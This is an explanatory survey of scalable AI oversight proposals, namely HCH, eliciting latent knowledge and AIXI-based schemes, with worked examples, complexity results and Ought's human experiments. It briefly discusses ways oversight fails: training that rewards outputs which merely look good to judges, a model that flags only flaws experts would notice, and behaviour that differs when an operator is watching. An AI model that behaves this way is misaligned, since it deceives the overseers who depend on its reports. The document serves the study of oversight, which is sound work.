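# AI oversight proposals that could not be run: HCH, eliciting latent knowledge, and schemes built on AIXI

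## What running an oversight proposal requires

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that studies how to supervise an AI system when the supervisor cannot fully check its work. The supervisor may be a person, a team, or a weaker AI that people trust more. The work may be an answer to a question, a computer program, or a plan whose effects will show only later. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, give two definitions. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues described the problem as using limited human oversight effectively during training. In 2022 Bowman and colleagues emphasized ability, describing the supervision of systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.

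Three groups of AI oversight proposals are stated precisely, but nobody has run them as written. The first is HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", in which a human answers questions with help from a machine that perfectly imitates that human using the same machine. The second consists of training strategies for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which aim to make a model report the information it has, including facts its overseers cannot observe. The third covers oversight of agents modelled on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized agent, which weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment and picks the actions with the highest expected reward.

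### Judging work that one cannot check

The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) identifies two situations in which human supervision runs into trouble: the AI agent works too fast for people to check, or the task requires knowledge the reviewer lacks. Speed is already a practical problem. Bodkin and colleagues cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and they found that human review comments per line fell in leading open-source AI projects as code output grew. They expect volume to overwhelm reviewers long before AI produces work that experts could not understand. HCH, ELK and the AIXI schemes mainly address that later problem, the gap in ability.

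In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) had 416 people judge 3,957 items with known answers, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe. Committees of three people were right on 62.5% of the items, and the AI model Sonnet on 65.3%. Of the items that Sonnet got wrong, unaided committees got 36.7% right. When the raters could see three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale, the share was 20.6%. Shi and colleagues chose datasets on which both people and models make mistakes, so these percentages do not describe oversight in general, and they caution that the comparison between aided and unaided raters is observational. The lower share is still a concern, because a supervisor is most useful on the items that the AI gets wrong.

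*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, states that to rule out misaligned behaviour, it would be enough for overseers to know everything the AI "knew" when it produced its outputs and always endorse those outputs correctly. Roughly speaking, ELK is an attempt to give overseers that knowledge, and HCH is an attempt to give them the judgement. The AIXI schemes instead change what the agent stands to gain or when it hands control to a human. Paul Christiano, who devised HCH and co-wrote the report that introduced ELK, told the interviewer Daniel Filan that if none of this works, by default he expects a gradual drift in which AI systems do most of the important thinking and people have less and less idea what is going on.

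### Training, loss and reward

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are long chains of simple calculations whose results depend on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the weights as the strengths of the connections between the network's nodes. Training starts from initial weights, runs the model on examples, and automatically adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes.

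To do this a developer needs a number for how bad a mistake is. That number is the loss. If a model gives outputs for n examples and ℓ₁ measures how far the first output lies from the wanted one, ℓ₂ the second, and so on, then the training loss is the average

L = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) / n.

The usual training method, gradient descent, calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower L, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers L, and repeats. It needs examples paired with the desired outputs, which researchers call labels.

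Often there is no single desired output, but someone can still score the model's output. In reinforcement learning the score is the reward, and training makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. In mathematics and programming, software can often compute the reward by comparing an answer with the known one or by running tests. Elsewhere the reward comes from human judgement, either directly or through a second model trained to predict it. This brings the oversight problem into training, which *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes as the problem of supplying accurate supervision when the task is too complex for people to verify. If the judges make systematic errors, training favours the outputs that please them, and Shi and colleagues warn of rewards for behaviour that "looks good" without being good.

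Generalization is what a trained model does on inputs that were not in its training data. The loss covers only the training examples, so two models can have the same loss and behave differently on other inputs. Suppose a company trains a model to label computer programs as safe or unsafe, using short programs that experts have read line by line. Training could produce a model that detects flaws, or one that detects only the flaws an expert would notice. If the two agree on every short program, they have the same loss. On a long program with a flaw that no expert would notice, the first answers "unsafe" and the second "safe". Nothing in the data favours the first model, which is the one the company wanted. If the experts mislabelled even a few of the short programs and the second model reproduces their mistakes, it has the lower loss.

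The unwanted result is possible but not certain. Which of the two models training produces depends on the network's architecture, the training method and the data, and in practice models often generalize much as their developers hoped. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, thought it plausible at first sight that a model trained to answer easy questions honestly would also answer hard ones honestly, but they were not willing to rely on it.

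### Updating over hypotheses

AIXI belongs to a different tradition, in which an agent keeps an explicit list of hypotheses about the world and a probability for each. The probabilities before any evidence form the prior. When evidence e arrives, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of a hypothesis H:

P(H | e) = P(e | H) × P(H) / P(e).

P(e | H) is the probability that hypothesis H assigned to the evidence in advance, and P(e) is the average of these probabilities over all hypotheses, weighted by the hypotheses' probabilities before the update. A hypothesis becomes more probable if it predicted the evidence better than average and less probable if it predicted it worse.

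An agent is unsure whether a lever gives a reward of 1 on 80% of pulls or on 20%, and it starts by assigning each hypothesis a probability of 0.5. If the first pull gives a reward, the probability of the 80% hypothesis rises to 0.8. If the second pull does too, the probability rises to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. The expected reward of the next pull is then 0.94 × 0.8 + 0.06 × 0.2, or about 0.76, so an agent that maximizes expected reward would pull again rather than accept a guaranteed reward of 0.5.

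Two limits of this procedure matter for oversight. A hypothesis missing from the list never gains any probability, however well it fits the evidence. And evidence cannot separate hypotheses that predict the same evidence. Suppose the list also includes a lever that pays on 80% of pulls only while an operator is watching. As long as the operator watches, this hypothesis predicts the same results as the generous lever, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at its prior value. This is the Bayesian counterpart of two models with equal loss. AIXI avoids the first limit by including every computable hypothesis. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that AIXI's prior gives exponentially more weight to simpler hypotheses. When hypotheses predict the same evidence, their relative probabilities depend only on this prior.

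### Three senses of "unrunnable"

A proposal is unrunnable if nobody can carry it out as stated, or if doing so would not show whether it met its own condition for success.

A proposal may contain an infinite process. In HCH, the human can consult a copy of the human, who can consult a further copy, and so on without end. The result of an infinite process can still be computed if some finite procedure gives the same result. For example, a short proof shows that the endless sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … equals exactly 1. If researchers instead stop the process early and hope to come close, they have an approximation, which can stand in for the original but differs from it in some properties.

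A proposal may instead require an incomputable calculation. A function is computable if some program returns its correct value for every input and then stops. To choose an action, AIXI has to weigh every computable hypothesis about its environment, and no program can do that exactly on any hardware. Some incomputable functions are still limit computable, which means that a program can approach the correct value step by step. One can stop such a program at any time, and its current answer will be close to correct if it has run long enough, but nobody knows how long that is. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that AIXI in its usual form is not even limit computable. They also showed that it becomes limit computable if one redefines how the agent values the future and accepts an agent that falls slightly short of the best.

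Finally, researchers may be able to code every part of a proposal and run it to completion, but still be unable to observe whether it succeeded. They can train a model with an ELK strategy and question it, but nobody can check its answers about facts hidden from human overseers. Nor can anyone check that the strategy would work for every model that training could plausibly produce, which is the worst-case standard Christiano and colleagues set.

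Calling a proposal unrunnable in any of these senses does not refute it. A refutation would show that the method fails when carried out, and a method that nobody can carry out has neither failed nor succeeded in a trial. Unrunnable proposals can also be useful. Genewein and colleagues use AIXI as an upper limit on what any agent could achieve, and compare it to thermodynamics, which does not translate directly into a recipe for a modern combustion engine. In Leike and Hutter's view, an ideal that is not at least limit computable would be useless as a guide to practical research. (Hutter co-wrote both papers and invented AIXI, so these opinions are not disinterested.) Christiano and colleagues argued that the search for a worst-case solution to ELK would be useful even if it found none, because experimenters would learn what to measure from where the best strategies fail.

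### Four questions to put to a design

The gap between a proposal and a working method extends beyond these three cases. Bodkin and colleagues reported in October 2026 no documented case of a frontier AI laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. Four questions help identify where a given design falls short.

The question of whether a computer can carry out a proposal applies to the design as stated. If the design calls for a perfect imitation of a human and an experimenter substitutes a trained model that imitates the human fairly well, the experiment shows only whether a different design can be run. The answer can also fall between yes and no, as it does for limit computable functions.

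An oversight proposal can be computable and still need more resources than anyone has. Chess is computable, because its game tree is finite and a program could in principle search all of it, but the tree is far too large for any real machine. Oversight also takes human judges' time and may reduce the supervised system's performance. Researchers call a safe method competitive if it needs only slightly more resources than the unsafe method it would replace and performs nearly as well. Christiano and colleagues made this part of the ELK problem by asking for a model that takes a similar amount of computation to train, runs in similar time and does its original task about as well. They worried that if unsafe systems turned out to be very effective, there would be strong incentives to build them anyway.

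Running an oversight proposal requires a way to measure whether it succeeds. Shi and colleagues could measure how often people and models erred because they had an answer key, and they used only datasets whose labels were at least 90% accurate. Such keys are easiest to find in fields where oversight is easiest. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* notes that the evidence for methods that reward individual reasoning steps comes mainly from mathematics and programming, while open-ended work by agents often lacks labels to check against. Researchers can work around this by hiding a known answer from the supervisor and testing whether the method recovers it, but this measures success only on problems someone has already solved.

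A small version of a proposal gives evidence about the full one if the property in question is already present at small scale and the changes that made the small version possible did not remove it. This can be studied directly by varying the capability gap between the overseer and the overseen model. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) notes that Engels and colleagues did this in 2025 to examine how the gap affects the probability of successful oversight. Such a trend supports a forecast as long as the cause of success stays the same. Christiano and colleagues feared that it would not, because a method that works only while the AI cannot outsmart its supervisor may give good results in every test and then break down quickly. In 2021 they considered the available models too weak to show some of the failures that concerned them. In the study by Shi and colleagues, people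 and models were about equally accurate, so it gives little guidance on supervising a model that is almost always right about questions on which its supervisors can only guess.

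## The HCH recursion and what it would cost

HCH began as an attempt to define a person's considered judgment. In *Implementing our considered judgment*, also published on Arbital, Christiano imagined a function J that returned the "right" answer to any question. With it he could build a machine that computed J("What should the machine do?") and then did it. The right answer to such a question is far from clear, so he described a procedure that tries to find it. Before answering one question, it would help to know the answers to all the related ones. For example, the length of a flight depends on the weather, the crew and the congestion at the destination, and the crew's competence depends on each of its members. Christiano therefore imagined spending a few days on a question with an oracle that would instantly answer any further question with the judgment he would have reached by the same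 process.

In January 2016 he gave the idea its name, in *Humans Consulting HCH*. He called the human Hugh. Because the machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would with the same machine at hand, consulting it amounts to consulting a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on. If H(Q, M) is the answer Hugh gives to question Q when he can consult machine M, then HCH is a machine M for which

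M(Q) = H(Q, M) for every question Q.

Christiano considered HCH the best way he knew to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely, though he added that it had plenty of problems. Overseers who want an AI to act as they would wish after long reflection need a definite standard to compare it with. Nobody can reflect for a thousand years, and it is hard to say what would become of a person who did, so HCH replaces that one long-lived thinker with many short-lived ones. Alex Zhu (2018) explained the reasoning in *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views. A person can make some progress on a question and hand the result to a copy, who makes a little more, so a chain of copies can stand in for one person thinking for a long time. Several chains can stand in for a team, and teams of teams for a corporation or even the intellectual work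 of an economy the size of the United States.

### One question, step by step

Ought, a non-profit that studied how machine learning could support deliberation, used multiplication as its example in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. Hugh has 15 minutes to answer the question "What is 351 × 5019?" He splits it and asks the machine for 300 × 5019, 50 × 5019 and 1 × 5019. Each goes to a separate copy of Hugh, who sees neither the original question nor the other two parts. The copy with 300 × 5019 asks a further copy for 3 × 5019, receives 15,057, adds two zeros and returns 1,505,700. The other two return 250,950 and 5,019. Hugh adds the three numbers and answers 1,761,669. To him, each answer seems to arrive instantly, however many copies worked on it.

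Proving a theorem could work the same way. In the comments on Christiano's post, Vaniver described a Hugh who cannot prove a conjecture but sees that he could with three intermediate results, so he asks a copy of himself for each one. The copy working on the first may need three smaller results in turn, and so on until a copy can easily prove its piece directly. The copies then pass proofs, disproofs and admissions of failure back up the tree. Because the copies cannot see each other's work, they might prove the same small result thousands of times.

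### Pointers and strong HCH

The version described so far is now known as weak HCH. Its copies exchange plain text, and each message has to be short enough to read in the time allowed. Ought noted that this rules out even sorting a list of a million items, because the list would be too long to give to the first copy. Pointers remove this limit. A pointer is a label that stands for a piece of data, and whoever receives it can either open it or pass it on unread. Hugh could ask "What is #1 × #2?", and the copy could pass both labels to its own copies without looking at either number. A whole book could be sent as a few sentences and a pointer to the next few, and so on.

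Strong HCH also lets people keep pointers to one another. In Ought's account, Hugh can send a follow-up message to a copy he has already consulted, and that copy continues from where the conversation stopped. He can also return to an earlier state of the same copy and ask it something else. In Zhu's slightly different description, the copies communicate directly and share an external memory. Either way, information can outlast a single consultation, which matters for any task that requires learning. Zhu also warned that most people used "HCH" for the weak version, while Christiano had come to mean the strong one.

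### Loops and frozen people

Another commenter, Richard Kennaway, asked how the recursion ends. If Hugh passes a question unchanged to the machine, so does his copy, who is the same person facing the same question. Vaniver agreed that this strategy creates an infinite chain of copies, none of whom answers the question. Hugh has to answer easy questions himself and ask the machine only questions that are smaller in some sense that guarantees the recursion ends, as the multiplications above were. He can also send a record of the questions asked so far, so that his copies can notice when they are about to repeat one that is still waiting for an answer higher in the chain.

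Kennaway replied that Hugh would then get only what he could have worked out on his own, but faster. That may be true of a Hugh with unlimited time and a perfect memory, but no such Hugh exists, and the purpose of HCH is to learn what he would have concluded.

If every chain of questions ends after finitely many steps, the queries are well-founded, and Hugh's behaviour determines every answer. The copies at the ends of the chains answer without help, their answers determine those of the copies just above them, and so on to the top. If some chains never end, the equation M(Q) = H(Q, M) can have several solutions or none. Each solution is called a fixed point because the process returns it unchanged. Suppose Hugh calls report A reliable exactly when the machine calls report B reliable, and calls B reliable exactly when the machine calls A reliable. A machine that calls both reliable satisfies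 the equation, and so does one that calls both unreliable. If Hugh instead asks the machine the same yes-or-no question he has received and gives the opposite answer, no machine satisfies the equation.

The commenter cousin_it suggested that HCH might return one "universal answer" to everything, worded so that any Hugh who reads it is brainwashed into repeating it. If Hugh consults the machine before every reply, this meets the definition of HCH. Christiano conceded that when the queries are not well-founded, HCH is not uniquely defined, even once the human is specified. He wrote that if a bad solution exists, somebody has to do the work of ruling it out, and that he would not count on a method finding the right one by magic. A method that approximates HCH without simulating all the people could therefore satisfy the definition and still give terrible answers.

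Even when every chain ends, timing is a problem. Hugh may have an hour for his question while the people below him need thousands of hours for theirs. As the commenter Rafael Harth observed, the scheme requires freezing Hugh whenever he consults a subtree until it has finished. People cannot be frozen, so Ought considered some substitutes. The clock alone could stop while Hugh waits, but he would go on thinking, which would defeat the purpose of the time limit. A new worker could take over after each consultation, using the previous worker's notes, but anything that worker knew and did not write down would be lost. Or Hugh could write a simple program in advance to combine the answers, which restricts how he can use them. Ought preferred the relay of workers. This is a reasonable design, but no one person thinks a question through from beginning to end, so it only approximates HCH even before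 AI models replace the people.

### The price of a finite tree

A limit on depth removes the infinite process. The people on the bottom level have no machine to consult, so the recursion has to stop there, and it gives one definite result. Under Christiano's post, cousin_it proposed ten levels in which each person has one day and can make ten queries, and asked for the hardest problem such a tree could solve. If everybody uses all ten queries, the number of people is

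1 + 10 + 100 + … + 10⁹ = (10¹⁰ − 1) / 9 = 1,111,111,111.

That makes 1,111,111,111 person-days, or about 3 million person-years, and an eleventh level would multiply the labour by ten. Ninety per cent of the people are on the bottom level, where they have a day to think and can't ask anyone else. If everyone can send all ten queries at once, the tree finishes in about ten days, but a billion people must be ready to work at the same time. If each query depends on the answer to the one before, only one person can work at any moment, and the answer takes 3 million years.

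Christiano guessed that a tree of this size was roughly enough to "go from no calculus to general relativity", at least with pointers, but said that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it replied that one day is not enough even to become fluent in calculus, and asked what a typical day would look like for people at different levels of the tree. Christiano did not answer in that thread.

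The main difficulty is memory rather than the amount of labour. Three million person-years is enough for a great deal of physics, but nobody in the tree remembers anything from before that day's work, whereas a calculus student practises for months and remembers what the practice taught. Everything a physicist learns over a career would have to exist as notes that people could use on the day they first saw them. Zhu considered the similar case of a human who does not know calculus and has to design a rocket. He thought this would be difficult for weak HCH but possible for strong HCH, where knowledge would build up in the shared memory and the people would work on it like ants in a colony. He also admitted that he was still somewhat confused about the details.

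### Versions built on a predictor, a learner or a market

Christiano called HCH itself an inaccessible ideal and defined three variants around things that people can build or organize:

- HCHᴾ is built on a prediction algorithm P. It is P's forecast of the answer that a human would give with HCHᴾ available to consult.
- max-HCHᴬ is built on a reinforcement learning algorithm A. A human scores A's outputs with help from max-HCHᴬ itself, and max-HCHᴬ is the output that A produces in pursuit of the highest score.
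- HCHᵐᵃʳᵏᵉᵗ is built on a market whose participants bet on a human's answer. It is the answer that the market forecasts when the human can consult HCHᵐᵃʳᵏᵉᵗ first.

HCHᴾ is different from P's prediction of HCH, though the two are easy to confuse. For HCHᴾ, a developer can have a real person answer a question with help from the current predictor, then use that answer as a training label. Suppose the predictor wrongly gives 250,590 for 50 × 5019. The person adds the three parts and gets 1,761,309, and this wrong total becomes the label for the original question. As long as the first mistake persists, the predictor can match the label exactly and still be wrong. The correct target for a prediction of HCH would be 1,761,669, the answer from the ideal tree, where every copy does what Hugh would do. That is a better target, but nobody can run the ideal tree to obtain the label. Christiano therefore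 expected HCHᴾ to make worse predictions but be easier to implement.

The version with scores has the same problem. Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH*, a slightly different text of the post, compares max-HCHᴬ with an agent that maximizes the score HCH itself would give. The second agent seems much more likely to act well, but conventional methods cannot train it because nobody can tell it what score HCH would have given.

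The variants are also self-referential. Harth suggested building HCHᴾ in rounds. The predictor first learns what the unaided human would say, and in each later round it learns from the result of the previous one. Every round requires training, and the exact HCHᴾ is the limit of infinitely many rounds, so developers can approximate the variants but never build them exactly.

Christiano wrote that the variants could at best match the capability of the predictor, learner or market inside them while also reflecting the human's enlightened judgment. His intuition was that max-HCHᴬ would probably match its learner, but that the predictor and market versions would probably fall short of theirs. A likely reason is that a predictor succeeds by giving the human's answer even when it could have found a better one, whereas a learner can propose good answers that the human can recognize but would never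 have thought of. A guarded human, who acts on few of the machine's suggestions, makes the system less capable but more likely to serve that human's interests. Christiano left open whether a prudent human could avoid this tradeoff.

### What HCH could compute

Complexity theory groups problems by how the time or memory a computer needs to solve them grows with their length. In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger used it to ask how powerful HCH would be if everything worked. His results, from *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* and the follow-up *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, concern yes-or-no problems. In the table, n is the length of the question, and a polynomial is an expression such as n² or n³. The class P is unrelated to the predictor P above.

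| Class | Problems a computer can solve with | What reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| P | time that grows as a polynomial in n | a model that imitates the unaided human |
| PSPACE | memory that grows as a polynomial in n | weak HCH, by the first proof |
| EXP | time that grows exponentially, as 2 to the power of a polynomial in n | weak HCH, by the second proof |
| R | any finite amount of time and memory | strong HCH |

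Each class contains the ones above it. The results are lower bounds, so HCH might be able to do more. They rest on the strong assumptions that the human can reliably solve every problem in P and nothing harder, that the model imitating the human has unlimited power, and that the human can consult the model during training. Another assumption is that the model reaches the lowest possible loss, so M(Q) = H(Q, M) for every question Q. A proposal "accesses" a class if, for each problem in the class, the human has a strategy that makes every such optimal model answer correctly, even if the human cannot check the answer.

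The first proof uses the copies to simulate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape one step at a time. Hugh receives a description of the whole tape, carries out one step by hand, and sends the new description to a copy, who carries out the next. When the machine halts, the last copy reports the result and everyone above passes it on. The description has to fit in a question that Hugh can read, so this works only for problems that can be solved with a moderate amount of memory, which make up the class PSPACE.

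For the second proof, Hubinger, with help from Sam Eisenstat, found a way to avoid sending the tape. Hugh receives a question such as "What state is the machine in at step i, and which symbol is it reading?" He works out the answer by asking three questions about step i − 1: what the state and symbol were, which symbol was immediately to the left, and which was immediately to the right. Even an enormous step number is short to write, since 2¹⁰⁰ has only 31 digits. Weak HCH can therefore follow a program for exponentially many steps, which gives EXP. With pointers, Hugh can instead store the tape as a chain of linked pieces and look only at the piece he needs, so strong HCH can run any program that eventually halts.

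These proofs don't account for how much human work is needed. In the second one, the number of copies at least doubles with each step of the program, so following a program for 100 steps takes more than 10³⁰ copies. A single person with a pencil could follow the same 100 steps in an afternoon. Most of the copies would be answering questions that others had already answered, because there are only about 10,000 different questions to ask. A shared table of answers, which Ought discussed as a practical measure, would remove the repetition, but weak HCH doesn't have one.

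A commenter on Hubinger's first post argued that if nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P, nobody can build one that implements exact HCH. Existing safety arguments for such proposals are about the exact version, so they would not show that the model people actually trained was safe. Another comment noted that this objection assumes PSPACE contains problems outside P, which nobody has proved. Researchers have proved that EXP does, so Hubinger's stronger result also strengthens the objection. But complexity classes fit real people badly, because they describe how difficulty grows with the length of the input, while people have fixed limits. One commenter said he could solve small cases of problems thought to lie outside P but could not multiply a trillion numbers together, although that problem is in P.

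The proofs also assume that the human is given the program. They show that a tree of people can follow instructions of any length, but not whether people working in short, separate sessions could write the instructions for a question nobody yet knows how to answer.

### Splitting hard questions into short pieces

Most of the hope for HCH rests on the assumption that people who do not know the big picture can solve difficult problems through what Ought, in *Factored Cognition*, called "small and mostly context-free contributions". Ought asked readers to imagine having 15 minutes to answer a question, with 100 fast copies of themselves to delegate to. Each copy also has 15 minutes and 100 assistants of its own, and so on. After five rounds of delegation there are 10,101,010,101 sessions, or about 288,000 person-years of work. Ought asked whether such a tree could explain, for instance, a field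 theory in which supersymmetry is spontaneously broken, if nobody in it had studied the subject.

The answer is yes only if every hard question can be split into easier ones, and someone can find that split within the time limit and combine the answers without having seen the work behind them. Zhu argued that difficult insights come from chains of smaller and easier ones. For example, progress on a mathematics problem can be split into listing possible approaches and trying each, and listing approaches can be split into comparing features of the problem with problems already solved. Go is even simpler, because a tree of people can search through the possible moves. Translation is harder, since fluent speakers cannot say how they do most of it. Zhu recalled Christiano suggesting that at some point one probably has to rely on a statistical regularity without breaking it down further.

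Zhu also argued more generally that enough ordinary thinking adds up to extraordinary thinking. Suppose a person with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's last theorem in 2,000 years, and that each drop of 20 IQ points multiplies the time needed by 100. A person with an IQ of 120 would then need 2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 years, or 2 billion. A tree with one-day sessions and ten queries per person supplies that much labour at 13 levels. But the argument is about one person who remembers all 2 billion years. Applying it to the tree assumes that short sessions can replace a long memory, which is the point in question.

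Errors are another problem. If everyone in a four-level tree with ten queries each is right 99% of the time, mistakes are independent, and a single uncaught mistake spoils the result, all 1,111 people are right only about once in 70,000 attempts. Ought recognized that a larger tree would need methods for making answers more reliable as well as more sophisticated. Asking several people and taking the majority view helps less when they are copies of the same person, because they may all make the same mistake.

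The tree can fail without anyone making a mistake that others nearby could notice. In an example from Zhu, an operator wants more revenue for YouTube, and one group of agents proposes increasing the number of views. Another group, which does not know what the views are for, does this by counting each view three times. Each group has done what it was asked, but revenue has not increased. Strong HCH could in principle let someone inspect the whole tree for such failures. But that person also has only a short session, so the inspection would have to be split into pieces, and Ought acknowledged that this would probably be difficult for the same reasons as the original problem.

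## Approximating HCH with trained models, human teams and trees of model calls

A ten-level tree of people needs more than a billion participants because every question goes to a separate person. Trained models can replace most of these people. Once a model has learned to answer as the people on the bottom level would, the people one level up can consult it instead of colleagues, and a better model can be trained on their answers. This procedure, iterated amplification, is the best-known attempt to approximate HCH. Other researchers have filled the tree with human volunteers or with language models that call themselves.

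### The loop of amplification and distillation

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(M) for the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model M. Each round starts with amplification, in which the human splits a question, gives the parts to copies of the current model Mₙ and combines their answers. In the distillation step that follows, a new model Mₙ₊₁ is trained on many such questions and answers until it can give the answer of Amp(Mₙ) directly, without the human and without splitting the question. The human uses copies of Mₙ₊₁ in the next round.

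The starting model can't help Hugh, so M₁ learns to imitate Hugh working alone, M₂ learns to imitate Hugh working with copies of M₁, and so on. If every imitation were perfect, Mₙ would give the same answers as a tree of n levels. With ten queries per person, M₁₀ would match the billion-person tree, yet each of its training examples would require only one session of Hugh's time and ten calls to M₉. A model that matched its own amplified version on every question would satisfy M(Q) = H(Q, M), the equation that defines HCH.

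For the models to approach HCH, several conditions must hold in every round. Hugh and his copies of Mₙ must be able to answer some questions that Mₙ cannot answer alone, or the next model has nothing new to learn. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, called this the key assumption and considered it modest, because ten copies that together do 10% better than one still provide a useful training signal. This condition is enough for the models to improve, but to resemble HCH, the new model must also closely reproduce Amp(Mₙ), both on the questions people care about and on every subquestion Hugh might later ask, so the training questions have to cover both. Hugh must treat the model's answers as he would treat answers from a copy of himself, which may be unwise if some of them are subtly wrong. And the model must keep answering in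 the same way outside its training data, which a low training loss does not guarantee. *An overview of 11 proposals* adds a safeguard in which Amp(M) also inspects M whenever the training target changes.

### How small errors grow

Suppose Hugh splits each question in two and needs both answers to be right, and suppose each round of training introduces a new error on 1% of questions. On questions that need no splitting, the model is right 99% of the time. One level up, both sub-answers and the new imitation must be right, so the share falls to 0.99³, or about 97%. After d levels of splitting it is

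0.99 to the power of (2ᵈ⁺¹ − 1),

which is 86% for three levels, 53% for five and 28% for six.

Hugh can stop this decline if he notices and repairs enough of the wrong sub-answers. If he catches 90% of them, the error rate settles at about 1.2%, however deep the questions go. As a rule of thumb, small errors stay small if the number of sub-answers he relies on, multiplied by the share of errors he misses, is less than one. With two sub-answers he has to catch more than half the errors, and with ten, more than 90%. These calculations assume that mistakes are independent and that Hugh never spoils a correct answer by trying to repair it. He also has to catch errors at this rate at every level, including those where the sub-answers concern things he could not have worked out himself.

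### Five algorithmic tasks

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested the loop on five small computing problems, such as finding the shortest path between two points in a network. The simplest used a permutation, a rule that sends each of up to 64 elements to some element, with no two going to the same place, and the model had to work out where an element ends up after a given number of steps. To follow eight steps from x, the overseer asks where four steps from x lead, receives y, and then asks where four steps from y lead. The answers for single steps come from the data and are always right.

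The overseer in these experiments was a hand-written program that split the questions, so no human took part. The training system ran four processes at once:

- The program answered some questions with the help of the current model X, and the system recorded each choice it made.
- A second model, H′, learned from these records to predict how the program would split questions and combine answers.
- H′ and copies of X answered many more questions.
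- X trained on those answers.

Because H′ did most of the overseer's work, the program had to answer only 6,000 to 24,000 queries per task, whereas ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct examples. X learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than a model trained on correct answers, though it needed about twice as much computation per question. Accuracy fell slightly with each extra level of splitting, but not enough to make the process fail.

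The training loop can use questions that would leave HCH without a definite answer. To find the first point on the shortest path from x to y, the program put that same question to X, took a second candidate that was either from X or a random neighbour of x, and kept whichever seemed closer to y. Passing a question down unchanged creates an endless chain in HCH, but in training the model that receives it has already learned something, so the overseer can compare the model's guess with an alternative and produce a slightly better one for the next version to learn.

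The experiments show that the loop can be stable when there are good ways to split a task and the overseer always finds them. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the experiments do not show whether humans can split interesting real-world tasks, or whether a model could learn the messy splits those tasks would require. They expected that, if all went well, the trained agent would approximate the behaviour of an exponentially large team of copies of the human. This remains a conjecture for human overseers, because the overseer in the tests was a program with no considered judgment to preserve.

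Even when the loop succeeds, the trained model does not retain the tree, and it may solve a problem in a completely different way from the overseer. Christiano and colleagues considered this flexibility an advantage because treating a problem as a whole can be far more efficient. But it also means that nobody can check the model's answer by reading the steps that led to it. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who co-founded Ought, explained that the trained network reproduces only the tree's inputs and outputs, since the tree itself is probably exponentially large. He suggested using methods for interpreting the network's internals to verify that it is faithful to its overseer.

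### People in place of copies

Ought studied the human part that the 2018 experiments had left out. In a July progress report, Ought (2018) announced two prototypes for splitting up questions, Patchwork and Mosaic. Mosaic became a web application in which each participant saw only one small workspace rather than the whole problem, and could ask subquestions. By December, Ought (2018) had run seven one-hour sessions with seven to ten people each, mostly on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college admission test. Participants usually had 90 seconds per workspace. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took the group at least one to two hours, so they finished only a few. Ought thought they could probably have solved many or all of the questions with more time.

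A second application, Relay, tested Ought's preferred replacement for a frozen Hugh. Each person worked on a programming puzzle for ten minutes, then left notes for the next. Participants made 281 attempts on 40 puzzles, about 47 hours in total, and solved four. Some of them could not have solved the puzzles alone either, and strangers sometimes introduced errors into each other's programs, so the low success rate cannot be attributed to splitting the work. Ought described all these trials as exploratory and concluded only that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

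The mechanical part of the idea went more smoothly. Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, turned the rules of a minimal programming language into questions and answers. After he worked through two short expressions, his software could reuse the recorded answers to evaluate any other expression. Like Hubinger's proofs, his work covers following a program but not inventing one.

In March 2019 Ought switched from having people produce answers in pieces to having them judge answers in pieces. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons. Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku, and if experts can already produce good answers, there is no need to rebuild those answers from fragments. Producing answers to even moderately interesting questions had also required extremely large trees. Judgments can help with training too, because a model that cannot copy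 a demonstration exactly needs some measure of which deviations are worse, and a judge's verdict can provide it. In the terms of the previous section, Ought had moved from a version of HCH that predicts human answers towards one that pursues human scores.

In the new experiments, a judge had to decide which of two answers about a music review was right, but the judge could read at most 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review, and one of them was trying to deceive the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each pair of replies went to another judge, who had to decide which was honest. These trees also grew large. In an extreme case, 22 people worked on 195 assignments over more than two months without reaching a verdict on the original question. Ought then had the experts agree on one branch to explore and concede the rest. In late 2019, it acknowledged that it had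 not yet shown the method worked reliably.

In its last report on these experiments, Ought (2020) used short arguments about Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert who had read a review wrote a claim that was clearly true or clearly false and supported it with quotations, and another expert chose quotations against it. The supporting quotations backed the claim directly at depth 1 and through intermediate claims at depth 2. Each judge saw only one step, several judges rated each step, and the method rejected the claim if any step seemed weak.

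| Depth of argument | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (claim alone) | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

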